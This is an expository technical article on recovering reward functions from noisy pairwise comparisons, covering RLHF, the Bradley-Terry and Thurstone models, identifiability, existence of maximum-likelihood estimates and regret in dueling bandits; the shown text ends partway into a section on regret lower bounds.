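# Recovering a reward function from noisy pairwise comparisons: identifiability, sample complexity and misspecified noise

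## Rewards, comparisons and the questions the theory asks

Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons means using many judgments of the form "A is better than B" to infer a number for each option that expresses its worth to the judge. The judgments are noisy, since two people who see the same pair often disagree, and one person may answer the same question differently on different days. Psychologists took up the problem in the 1920s, when they wanted scales for qualities that no instrument could measure. Chess ratings use a similar idea, and AI developers now use it where they cannot write down what they want as a formula. The mathematical theory covers how much a learner can infer from such judgments, how many it needs, how much it loses by acting before it has finished learning, and what errors follow from a wrong model of the noise.

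### Rewards, policies and returns

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the reward function is usually part of a Markov decision process. This process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

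Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of a target of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that follows, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted:

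G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and four successive readings are 65, 67, 69 and 71. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the return is 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. A room that stays at 65 has a return of 0. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaging over the randomness in the environment and in the policy.

For a language model, the structure is usually much simpler. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends there, so the return is the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Theorists call this one-step case a contextual bandit. Many results hold only for this case and do not automatically carry over to longer trajectories, where a judge sees two whole sequences and the learner must work out which steps were good.

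### Why people compare and do not score

A person could supply rewards directly, for example by scoring each trajectory or response out of 100, but such scores are hard to calibrate. Two raters may give the same response 70 and 50, and one rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a case in which researchers had to run eight more experiments, using images from seven earlier sessions, just to put the scores on a common scale.

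In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning participants either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. To measure errors the same way in both groups, they converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. They were nearly the same for advertising taglines (31% and 29%), but taglines have no correct rating, so "error" there means the rate at which participants disagreed. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. For the distances, the median time was 84 seconds for comparing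 and 305 for giving numbers.

This is a little surprising, because anyone with two scores can work out the comparison, so scores should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them. But one comparison gives at most one bit, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, and preferring comparisons only if they are low enough in noise.

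Comparisons can have an advantage over scores even when no human is judging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players, and in one test they replaced the human judge with the true reward. On the robotics tasks, a learner that predicted comparisons did much better than one that predicted total scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently ahead.

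Comparisons are less noisy than scores in these experiments, but they are still noisy. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowd workers, and about 73% among the labellers at OpenAI.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons as a stand-in for a reward that nobody can specify. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a neural network to the choices so that it predicted a reward, and trained an agent to maximise the prediction while further comparisons came in. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement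 Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model r to them, and finally adjust the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This keeps the policy near its starting point π_ref, because a policy that moves far from it tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one of several components in the later training of language models. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, has developed alongside it, and many teams replace some or all of the human judges with AI models.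 RLHF is still the dominant method for training on preferences.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its noise

To fit a reward, the learner needs a formula that ties rewards to choices. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The probability that the judge prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equivalently, each option has a strength e^r and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two options' total strength. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102, because only the difference enters the formula.

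Boltzmann noise is the same model with an inverse temperature β, so that the probability becomes σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). When the judge compares trajectories, returns take the place of the rewards r(a) and r(b). At β = 0 the choices are coin flips, and as β grows they approach error-free ones. A judge with β = 1 who faces a difference of 4 behaves just like a judge with β = 4 who faces a difference of 1. Choices alone therefore cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, and most authors simply set β to 1. (In work on language models the letter often stands for the weight of the penalty, written τ above.)

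The link function turns a reward difference z into a probability. Here it is the logistic function σ. If the judge perceives each difference with an added, normally distributed error, as in the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model, the link is instead the cumulative normal distribution. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, reasoning that people make slips even when one option is far better. Their probability is therefore 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, which never exceeds 0.95.

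| Reward difference | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = ¼ | Normal, unit variance | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | above 0.999 | 0.93 |

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. With n comparisons, in which the judge preferred wᵢ to lᵢ, the learner maximises the log-likelihood

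Σᵢ log σ(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)).

If option a wins 7 of 10 comparisons with option b, the log-likelihood is 7 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d), where d is the unknown reward of a minus that of b. It peaks where σ(d) = 0.7, at d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If a had won all ten, the log-likelihood would keep rising with d and no finite estimate would exist, which is one reason theorems in this field often assume bounded rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of the options' known features, the problem becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between those features.

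### Four questions about the fit

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited comparisons of the given kind determine it, possibly up to stated changes such as adding a constant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the basic argument for Boltzmann noise with a known β. Because σ is invertible, exact choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two trajectories, and therefore every return up to one shared constant. More than one reward function can still be consistent with those returns. For example, if a thermostat earns rewards of 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, the return of every trajectory of a given length rises by the same amount, so no number of comparisons between trajectories of that length can distinguish the two reward functions.

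Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Estimating a single reward difference of 1 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,950 comparisons of that pair by the standard large-sample approximation. A difference of 4 takes about 21,750, because the judge picks the better option almost every time and the size of the gap must be estimated from the rare exceptions.

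Regret matters when the learner has to act while it is still learning. It is the total value lost so far by not always choosing the best option. If the best dish on a menu is worth 10 to the diners, and a cook who is still learning their tastes serves dishes worth 6, 8 and 10 on three evenings, the regret is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. A learner can keep regret low without finding out exactly how bad the bad options are.

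Misspecification is a mismatch between the model that the learner fits and the process that produced the judgments. Suppose the judge answers at random 10% of the time, but the learner fits the plain Bradley-Terry model to a single pair. Even with unlimited data, the learner estimates a true difference of 4 as 2.65 and a true difference of 1 as 0.89. The larger difference shrinks by a third and the smaller by about a ninth, so the distortion is more than a change of scale. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model generally converges to a KL projection, the member of the model family whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. Hardly anyone believes the model literally, so the practical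 question is how much the mismatch matters. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality false in practice, but use it as an optimistic simplification.

### Reward, order or policy

"Recovering the reward" can mean several things, and theorems that look alike may guarantee different ones. The most demanding aim is to recover the reward values themselves, up to a constant. This requires cardinal information, which is how much better one option is than another. Recovering a ranking requires only ordinal information, which is which of two options is better. Many people care about neither the values nor the ranking and want a policy that performs well.

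Knowing the order of the rewards is not always enough to choose a good policy. Suppose a parcel can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost. One route delivers it tomorrow for certain, while another delivers it today with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the risky route is better, with an expected reward of 1.2 against 1. If they are 2, 1.5 and 0, the safe route is better, although the order of the outcomes is the same. A judge who compared these outcomes without error would give identical answers in both cases. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noiseless comparisons are not enough when outcomes depend on chance. A judge with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 would prefer "tomorrow" to "lost" 73% of the time in the first case and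 82% in the second, so a learner could use the judge's errors to tell the cases apart, but only if it knew the form of the noise.

In other respects, finding a good policy requires less than recovering the reward. Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by the same positive number, does not change the optimal policy. Large errors on options that no sensible policy would choose are also harmless unless they make those options look attractive. But the reward must be accurate in the situations the policy leads to, and these may be rare or absent in the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem when they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

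## From 1927: scales of scores from paired comparisons

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used the inconsistency of a judge's answers to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. If the same judge gives different answers about the same pair, the impression that a specimen makes must fluctuate. The judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. When two specimens are close in quality, the order of their impressions often reverses, and so does the judge's answer. This rarely happens when they are far apart, so the proportion of answers in each direction measures the distance between them.

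Let r₁ and r₂ be the typical impressions of two specimens, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and ρ the correlation between them. Thurstone's law is

r₁ − r₂ = x₁₂ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed proportion of preferences for specimen 1 below it. For a proportion of 0.84, x₁₂ is about 1.

The law has too many unknowns if every pair has its own correlation. With one correlation for the whole series, n specimens give n(n − 1)/2 proportions and 2n − 1 unknowns, so the judge must compare at least five specimens. Thurstone simplified the law in stages, ending with Case V, which assumes that the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large for every specimen. Their standard deviation then serves as the unit, and the law becomes r₁ − r₂ = √2 · x₁₂. If the judge prefers one specimen to another 84% of the time,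 the two are about 1.41 units apart. Thurstone warned against assuming equal fluctuations without an experimental test, but later theorists mostly built on Case V.

### Chess players, treatments and choice sets

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to the same problem through chess. When every player meets every other equally often, the number of wins gives a reasonable ranking, but in an unbalanced tournament it can be misleading. Suppose A and B split ten games, and B wins nine out of ten against C, whom A never meets. B has won 14 of 20 games and A only 5 of 10, but the only evidence comparing A with B is their even score against each other.

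Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player a positive strength u and set the probability that a beats b to u_a/(u_a + u_b). He then chose the strengths that made the observed results most probable. In the example, A and B come out equally strong, and C one ninth as strong. With u = e^r, this is the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry published it.

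Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out that Zermelo stated the formula without deriving it. Zermelo proved, however, that in a balanced tournament his ranking agrees with the ranking by total score, and he applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. Few people noticed Zermelo's paper, and David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, date its discovery by statisticians to the mid-1960s, though Glickman found a passing citation from 1955.

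Bradley and Terry therefore seem to have arrived at the formula on their own in 1952, while looking for a way to analyse experiments in which judges compare treatments two at a time. In a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes, they recommended working with the logarithms of the strengths, because these lie on a linear scale. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the United States introduced in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation about ten years later, rest on the same model.

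R. Duncan Luce supplied a reason for the formula in 1959. His Choice Axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. If T is the full set of options and S a smaller set within it, the probability of choosing i from S is

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ_{k in S} p_T(k).

If a café's customers choose coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%, then on a day without milk they should choose coffee 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the time, because removing an option leaves the ratio between the other options' probabilities unchanged. If each option's strength is its probability in the full set, applying this rule to two available options gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

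*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the model, including one from maximising entropy and one from minimising the number of arithmetic operations in the formula. This variety explains why so many people have found the model independently. It gives less support to the idea that people actually choose this way, because most of the derivations start from what would be convenient or elegant. Luce's axiom, at least, is a claim that experimenters can test.

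### From noise to a link function

In Thurstone's model, a judge perceives option a as r(a) + ε_a and option b as r(b) + ε_b, with independent errors from the same distribution, and picks the one with the larger perceived value. Depending on the error distribution, this gives either of the two common link functions.

If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation s√2. Option a wins when this difference does not outweigh r(a) − r(b), so

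P(a ≻ b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit form, and with s = 1 it is Thurstone's Case V.

Now suppose that the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Write u_a for e^(r(a)). The perceived value of a is then at most x with probability exp(−u_a e^(−x)), and its density is u_a e^(−x) exp(−u_a e^(−x)). Option a wins if its perceived value is some x and that of b is lower. Adding this up over all x gives

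P(a ≻ b) = ∫ u_a e^(−x) exp(−(u_a + u_b)e^(−x)) dx = u_a/(u_a + u_b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The integral equals u_a/(u_a + u_b) because the integrand is that ratio times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength u_a + u_b, and a density integrates to 1. If the errors are 1/β times as large, the same steps give σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), so the inverse temperature β is the reciprocal of the noise scale.

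Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale for the Gumbel distribution that Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. Suppose that an impression results from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is approximately normal, which gives the probit form. If the mind registers only the strongest, the impression follows one of three extreme-value distributions, all of which lead to the Bradley-Terry model. The Gumbel distribution arises when the stimuli are, for example, normal or exponential.

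The choice rarely matters much in practice, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The rescaled logistic curve σ(1.7z) stays within 0.01 of the normal curve Φ(z) for every z. The relative difference is large only in the tails. At z = 4, the worse option wins about once in 900 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 31,600 under the normal model.

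### What known probabilities determine

Suppose now that a learner knows the exact probability p of the judge preferring a to b, strictly between 0 and 1, and that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Since σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)) = e^z,

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(r(a) − r(b)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b, so log-odds are score differences measured in units of the noise. With β set to 1, we can recover scores from the comparison graph, whose nodes are the options and whose edges join options that the judge has compared. We give one option a score of 0, then find the score of every option reachable from it by following a path and adding up the log-odds of each option over the one before it.

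If a panel compares red wines only with red and white only with white, the comparison graph has two connected components. Adding the same amount to every white wine's score doesn't change the probabilities for the compared pairs, so knowing those probabilities determines the scores only up to one constant per component. Knowing the probability for one red-white pair as well would leave one constant for all the wines. In data for language models, where judges compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

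In Zermelo's notation, adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same number, so he required the strengths to sum to a fixed total. Glickman notes that statisticians now usually require the scores to sum to zero. Neither convention separates β from the scale of the scores. For example, scores of (0, 1, 2) with β = 1 and scores of (0, 0.5, 1) with β = 2 both give a probability of 0.731 for each neighbouring pair and 0.881 for the outer pair. Thurstone later described his law's unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

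The ratio of score differences is the same in both versions of the example, since the step from the first option to the second equals the step from the second to the third. This ratio is cardinal information, and it is enough for choosing between gambles but not for comparing judges. If one judge's fitted scores are twice as spread out as another's, the first judge may care twice as much or may be half as noisy.

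Even the ratios depend on the noise being equal for every option. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone constructed three specimens whose impressions fluctuate by different amounts. One gap on the scale is 1.5 times as large as the other, yet the judge notices both 71% of the time. A learner who assumed equal fluctuations would infer that the gaps are equal.

### When no scores exist

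So far the scores have been given and the probabilities followed from them. Starting from an arbitrary table of probabilities, there may be no Bradley-Terry scores that produce it. Around any closed loop, score differences cancel:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

The log-odds around every cycle in the comparison graph must therefore also sum to zero. This condition is sufficient as well as necessary for the scores to be consistent. If it holds, any two walks from the starting option to the same destination give the same total, because together they form a cycle.

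Suppose that the log-odds of a over b and of b over c are both 1, which means probabilities of 0.731. Scores can fit these preferences only if the log-odds of a over c are 2, a probability of 0.881. If the judge in fact prefers a to c with probability 0.80, the log-odds are only 1.39, so no scores fit. The judge is not irrational in the ordinary sense, because the order is a, b, c throughout and the preference for a over c is stronger than either of the others.

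For three options, the condition is equivalent to p_ab · p_bc · p_ca = p_ac · p_cb · p_ba. Each side is the probability that three separate comparisons produce one of the two possible contradictory circles, so the two circles are equally likely under the Bradley-Terry model. For the judge above, their probabilities are 0.107 and 0.058. Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good on marking chess players, and note that it is also Andrey Kolmogorov's test for whether a random process looks the same forwards and backwards in time.

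The condition tests the scores and the logistic link together, so a judge who violates it may still have scores. Suppose a judge answers at random 37% of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, with adjacent scores 1.87 apart. This judge would produce the same probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.80.

The condition imposes more constraints as more pairs are compared. If the judge has compared all pairs among n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 probabilities but only n − 1 free score differences. That leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent constraints, which is one for three options and 36 for ten. A graph without cycles has no constraints. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, and the learner may score each response separately, then any probabilities are consistent with some scores. Testing the model would require at least three responses to the same prompt.

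Pukdee and colleagues restate the condition for datasets of winners and losers: for each prompt, the ratio between how often y beats y′ and how often y′ beats y must equal h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. They also show that a dataset meets this condition if its builder draws the winner from one source and the loser independently from another. Suppose engineers label every answer from a strong model as the winner over an answer from a weak one. The data then fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one. No judge compared the answers, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores reflect anyone's values. When the condition fails, maximum likelihood still returns the scores of the KL projection.

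### Ford's condition for finite data

A different problem arises when the model is right but the learner has only a finite number of comparisons. Setting β to 1, let W_i be the number of times option i won and n_ij the number of comparisons between i and j. The log-likelihood is

Σᵢ W_i r_i − Σ_{i<j} n_ij log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

The results enter only through the win totals. Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives

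W_i = Σⱼ n_ij σ(r_i − r_j),

so at the maximum each option's actual wins equal the wins that the model predicts for it. An option that never loses has as many wins as comparisons, Σⱼ n_ij. But σ is below 1 at every finite score, so the right-hand side is always too small. Raising the option's score always improves the fit, and the estimate goes to infinity. An option that never wins goes to minus infinity for the same reason.

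This can happen even if every option has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won every game against C and D. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the probability of the results within each pair, but it always makes the results between the pairs more probable, so the estimated gap between the pairs is infinite.

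L. R. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. For every division of the options into two non-empty groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first. Equivalently, the graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison must be strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any option to any other by following the arrows.

Ford's condition is enough because it guarantees that, if the scores move steadily in any direction except a common shift of all the scores, some option has beaten another whose score is rising relative to its own. The log-likelihood of that result falls without limit and no other term can rise above zero, so the total log-likelihood must eventually fall in every such direction. It is also strictly concave, apart from the common shift, so it has a single finite maximum.

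Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what happens to each pair of options when the condition fails. If paths of wins lead both from i to j and from j to i, the fitted probability that i beats j is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from i to j, that probability is 1. If no path leads either way, every probability fits equally well, as with two players who have each beaten a third and have not played anyone else.

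This is all consistent with the identification result, which assumed known probabilities and needed only a connected graph. The infinite estimates come from a shortage of upsets. If two options are 4 apart and are compared ten times, the better one will win every comparison 83% of the time, and the estimated gap will then be infinite although the true gap is not. Much later, statisticians settled the separate question of error rates at moderate sample sizes.

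Butler and Whelan recommend checking the graph first, because the standard algorithms give no clear warning. Zermelo's algorithm, which Bradley and Terry and then Ford found again, starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each strength u_i by

W_i / Σⱼ [n_ij/(u_i + u_j)].

Ford proved that Zermelo's iteration converges whenever finite estimates exist, though it can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a faster related iteration and proves that it reaches the same unique maximum. If the estimates are infinite, the values in Zermelo's iteration keep growing slowly until it reaches a limit set by the programmer. Glickman describes one remedy, which is to start from a prior distribution over the strengths. The estimates then stay usable even for a player who has won every game, but for such players they depend heavily on the prior.

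### What choices reveal about the noise

Thurstone chose the normal curve tentatively and suggested that others try different shapes. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) asked whether choice data could ever show which shape is correct. He considered all models in which the judge adds independent errors from a single distribution to the items' scores and picks the item with the highest total.

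Pairwise choices alone usually don't determine the error distribution. They depend only on the difference between two errors, and different error distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. Flipping the Gumbel distribution left to right, for example, changes its shape, but the difference between two draws is still logistic. Yellott found that the normal distribution is the only important exception, because no other error distribution can reproduce all its predictions for pairs.

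This ambiguity is harmless for a learner who has only pairwise data and wants only scores, because the likelihood depends on the noise only through the link function. It matters when the judge chooses from three options. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, ordinary and flipped Gumbel noise both give pairwise probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. But the judge picks the highest-scoring of all three options 66.5% of the time with ordinary Gumbel noise and 70.2% with flipped noise. Yellott proved that once triples are included, Gumbel noise is the only kind that always agrees with Luce's Choice Axiom.

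Yellott conjectured that three options would be enough to tell any two noise distributions apart. A year later, in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), he refuted this by constructing infinitely many pairs of distributions that no experiment with three options can distinguish. Their curves oscillate rapidly and are implausible as models of perception, and the result for Gumbel noise still holds.

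Yellott also found a condition, weaker than Luce's axiom, that singles out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. If each cup or glass has its own independent error, the appeal of each drink in the second choice is that of the best of its k servings. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of k raises every drink's appeal by the same amount, log k, so the probabilities do not change. With normal noise, the best of k varies less and less as k grows, so the favourite drink's share approaches 100%.

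## From 2009: regret in dueling bandits

Zermelo fitted players' strengths to a tournament that was already over. A search engine that learns from its users has to show them results to get each comparison, and they may find those results useless. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) started from this case. A search company may have several retrieval functions, which are rules for ranking documents, without knowing which one its users would prefer. It can mix the results of two functions in a single list and see which function's results get more clicks. Each list yields one noisy comparison, and the company wants as few lists as possible to contain results from a bad function.

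### Two options in each round

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, a learner picks one option per round and sees a numerical payoff. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options, sees only which one wins, and pays for the inferiority of both. If a* is the best option, the deficit of an option a is

Δ(a) = P(a* ≻ a) − ½.

Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, define two kinds of regret for a finite number K of options. Strong regret counts the deficits of both options the learner picked, and weak regret counts only that of the better one. An option's deficit is the probability that users prefer the best option to it, minus 0.5. If users prefer the best option to a 70% of the time and to b 60% of the time, a round with a and b adds (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 to the strong regret and 0.1 to the weak regret. Yue and colleagues add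 the two deficits without halving the sum, so their strong regret figures are twice as large as the ones below.

The learner may also pick the same option twice. Comparing a* with itself adds no regret, but the outcome is a fair coin toss and carries no information. To keep strong regret low, the learner must therefore almost stop gathering information at some point. Weak regret does not require this, since the learner can compare a* with any other option without adding to it. Weak regret suits a writing assistant that shows two drafts to a user who takes the better one and ignores the other. Most work concerns strong regret, as *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* notes. From here on, "regret" means strong regret.

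Yue and Joachims first studied a continuous version, in which each option is a point in a d-dimensional space, such as the list of weights in a ranking formula. Their learner compares its current point with a nearby point in a random direction and takes a small step in that direction if the nearby point wins. They proved that, given a concave reward and a smooth link function, the expected regret after T rounds is at most of order T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so cutting it by a factor of ten takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

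### What one pair implies about another

With a finite list of options, much faster learning is possible if the results for one pair say something about other pairs. Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a true order. Write ε(a, b) for P(a ≻ b) − ½. For any a better than b and b better than c, they require two conditions:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: ε(a, c) ≥ max{ε(a, b), ε(b, c)}.
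- The stochastic triangle inequality: ε(a, c) ≤ ε(a, b) + ε(b, c).

The Bradley-Terry model implies both conditions. Transitivity holds because σ is increasing and the reward difference between a and c is at least as large as the difference between a and b or between b and c. The triangle inequality holds because σ flattens as the difference grows, so the advantage of a over c is at most the sum of the other two advantages. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the three advantages are 0.231, 0.231 and 0.381. The converse fails, since the judge in the previous section with probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.80 satisfies both conditions but no Bradley-Terry scores fit.

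Even these weaker conditions can fail in practice. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) reports comparisons of six retrieval functions on the search engine of a large archive of scientific papers. The third function beat the fourth, and the fourth beat the fifth, 54% of the time each, but the third beat the fifth only 51% of the time. The paper relaxes transitivity by letting the best option's advantage fall short of the required amount by a factor γ, which makes the regret bound proportional to γ⁷. In one later set of experiments with 16 retrieval functions, γ was 4.85, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000.

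### Eliminating options one by one

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, starts by choosing a random option as the incumbent. It compares the incumbent with every other remaining option in turn, one comparison each, and then goes round again. For each opponent it records the incumbent's win rate, with a margin of error of

√(log(1/δ)/n), where δ = 1/(TK²)

and n is the number of comparisons between the two so far. When the whole interval for an opponent lies above ½, the algorithm drops that opponent. When the whole interval lies below ½, the opponent becomes the new incumbent and the old one drops out. At that moment the algorithm also drops every option that was trailing the old incumbent, even by a single comparison, and resets the counts. Transitivity justifies this last step, because an option that has clearly beaten the incumbent is very probably better than one that was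 losing to it. Once a single option remains, the learner shows it against itself until the end.

If the best option beats the second best with probability ½ + ε, the expected regret is at most of order

(K/ε) log T.

Telling apart two options separated by a gap ε takes about (log T)/ε² comparisons. Each comparison adds about ε to the regret, so a match between them adds about (log T)/ε. Dropping options early keeps the expected number of matches proportional to K, so the total expected regret is on the order of K(log T)/ε. Closely matched options therefore add the most regret, although each mistake between them adds little. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order across all the problems they allow.

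Older methods for finding the best of several options from noisy comparisons count every comparison equally, and they can incur high regret. A knockout tournament may pair two equally bad options. Deciding between them takes a very long time, and every comparison adds nearly the maximum regret. Interleaved Filter avoids this by comparing the incumbent with all its remaining rivals at once, so a strong option soon beats a weak incumbent and ends its comparisons with other weak options.

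### A champion and a challenger

Interleaved Filter requires T in advance and assumes a complete order of the options. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) removed both requirements with an algorithm called RUCB. It needs only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The other options may beat one another in any pattern.

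In round t, RUCB computes an optimistic estimate for each ordered pair:

u(a, b) = (wins of a over b)/n + √(α log t/n),

where n is the number of comparisons between a and b, and α is a constant that sets how cautious the algorithm is. If n is 0, the estimate is set above 1. The champion is a random choice among the options c with u(c, b) ≥ ½ for every b, so it is an option that might still be the best. The challenger is the option d with the highest u(d, c), where u(c, c) counts as ½. The judge compares the two, and the algorithm updates its counts. A champion meets itself only when no rival has an optimistic chance above ½ of beating it.

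The proof rests on the width of the intervals. Suppose that the true probabilities all lie within their intervals, and that RUCB picks an inferior option i as champion and another inferior option j as challenger. Since i qualified as champion, u(i, j) ≥ ½. Since RUCB chose j and not a* as challenger,

u(j, i) ≥ u(a*, i) ≥ P(a* ≻ i) = ½ + Δ(i).

The interval for i beating j therefore extends from at most ½ − Δ(i) to at least ½, so its width is at least Δ(i). The width is 2√(α log t/n), so n is at most 4α log t/Δ(i)². Every pair that includes an inferior option has a similar limit.

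Summing over all pairs gives a regret bound of order K² log t. In a later version under the same title, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) reduced this to K log t by adding a randomised step to the choice of champion.

Zoghi and colleagues tested the first version on simulated users and up to 64 retrieval functions. Its long-run regret was between a fifth and a tenth of that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest earlier algorithm. However, they set α to 0.51, and their theorem guarantees almost nothing at that value. The intervals become reliable only after an initial phase, and for 16 options and 90% confidence the theorem's upper limit on this phase is about 10^256 rounds. With α = 1 the phase lasts at most 7,680 rounds, but the logarithmic part of the regret bound nearly doubles.

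### The least possible regret

These bounds give the order of growth but not the constant in front of log T. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) found the exact constant in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. They consider learners whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem with a Condorcet winner.

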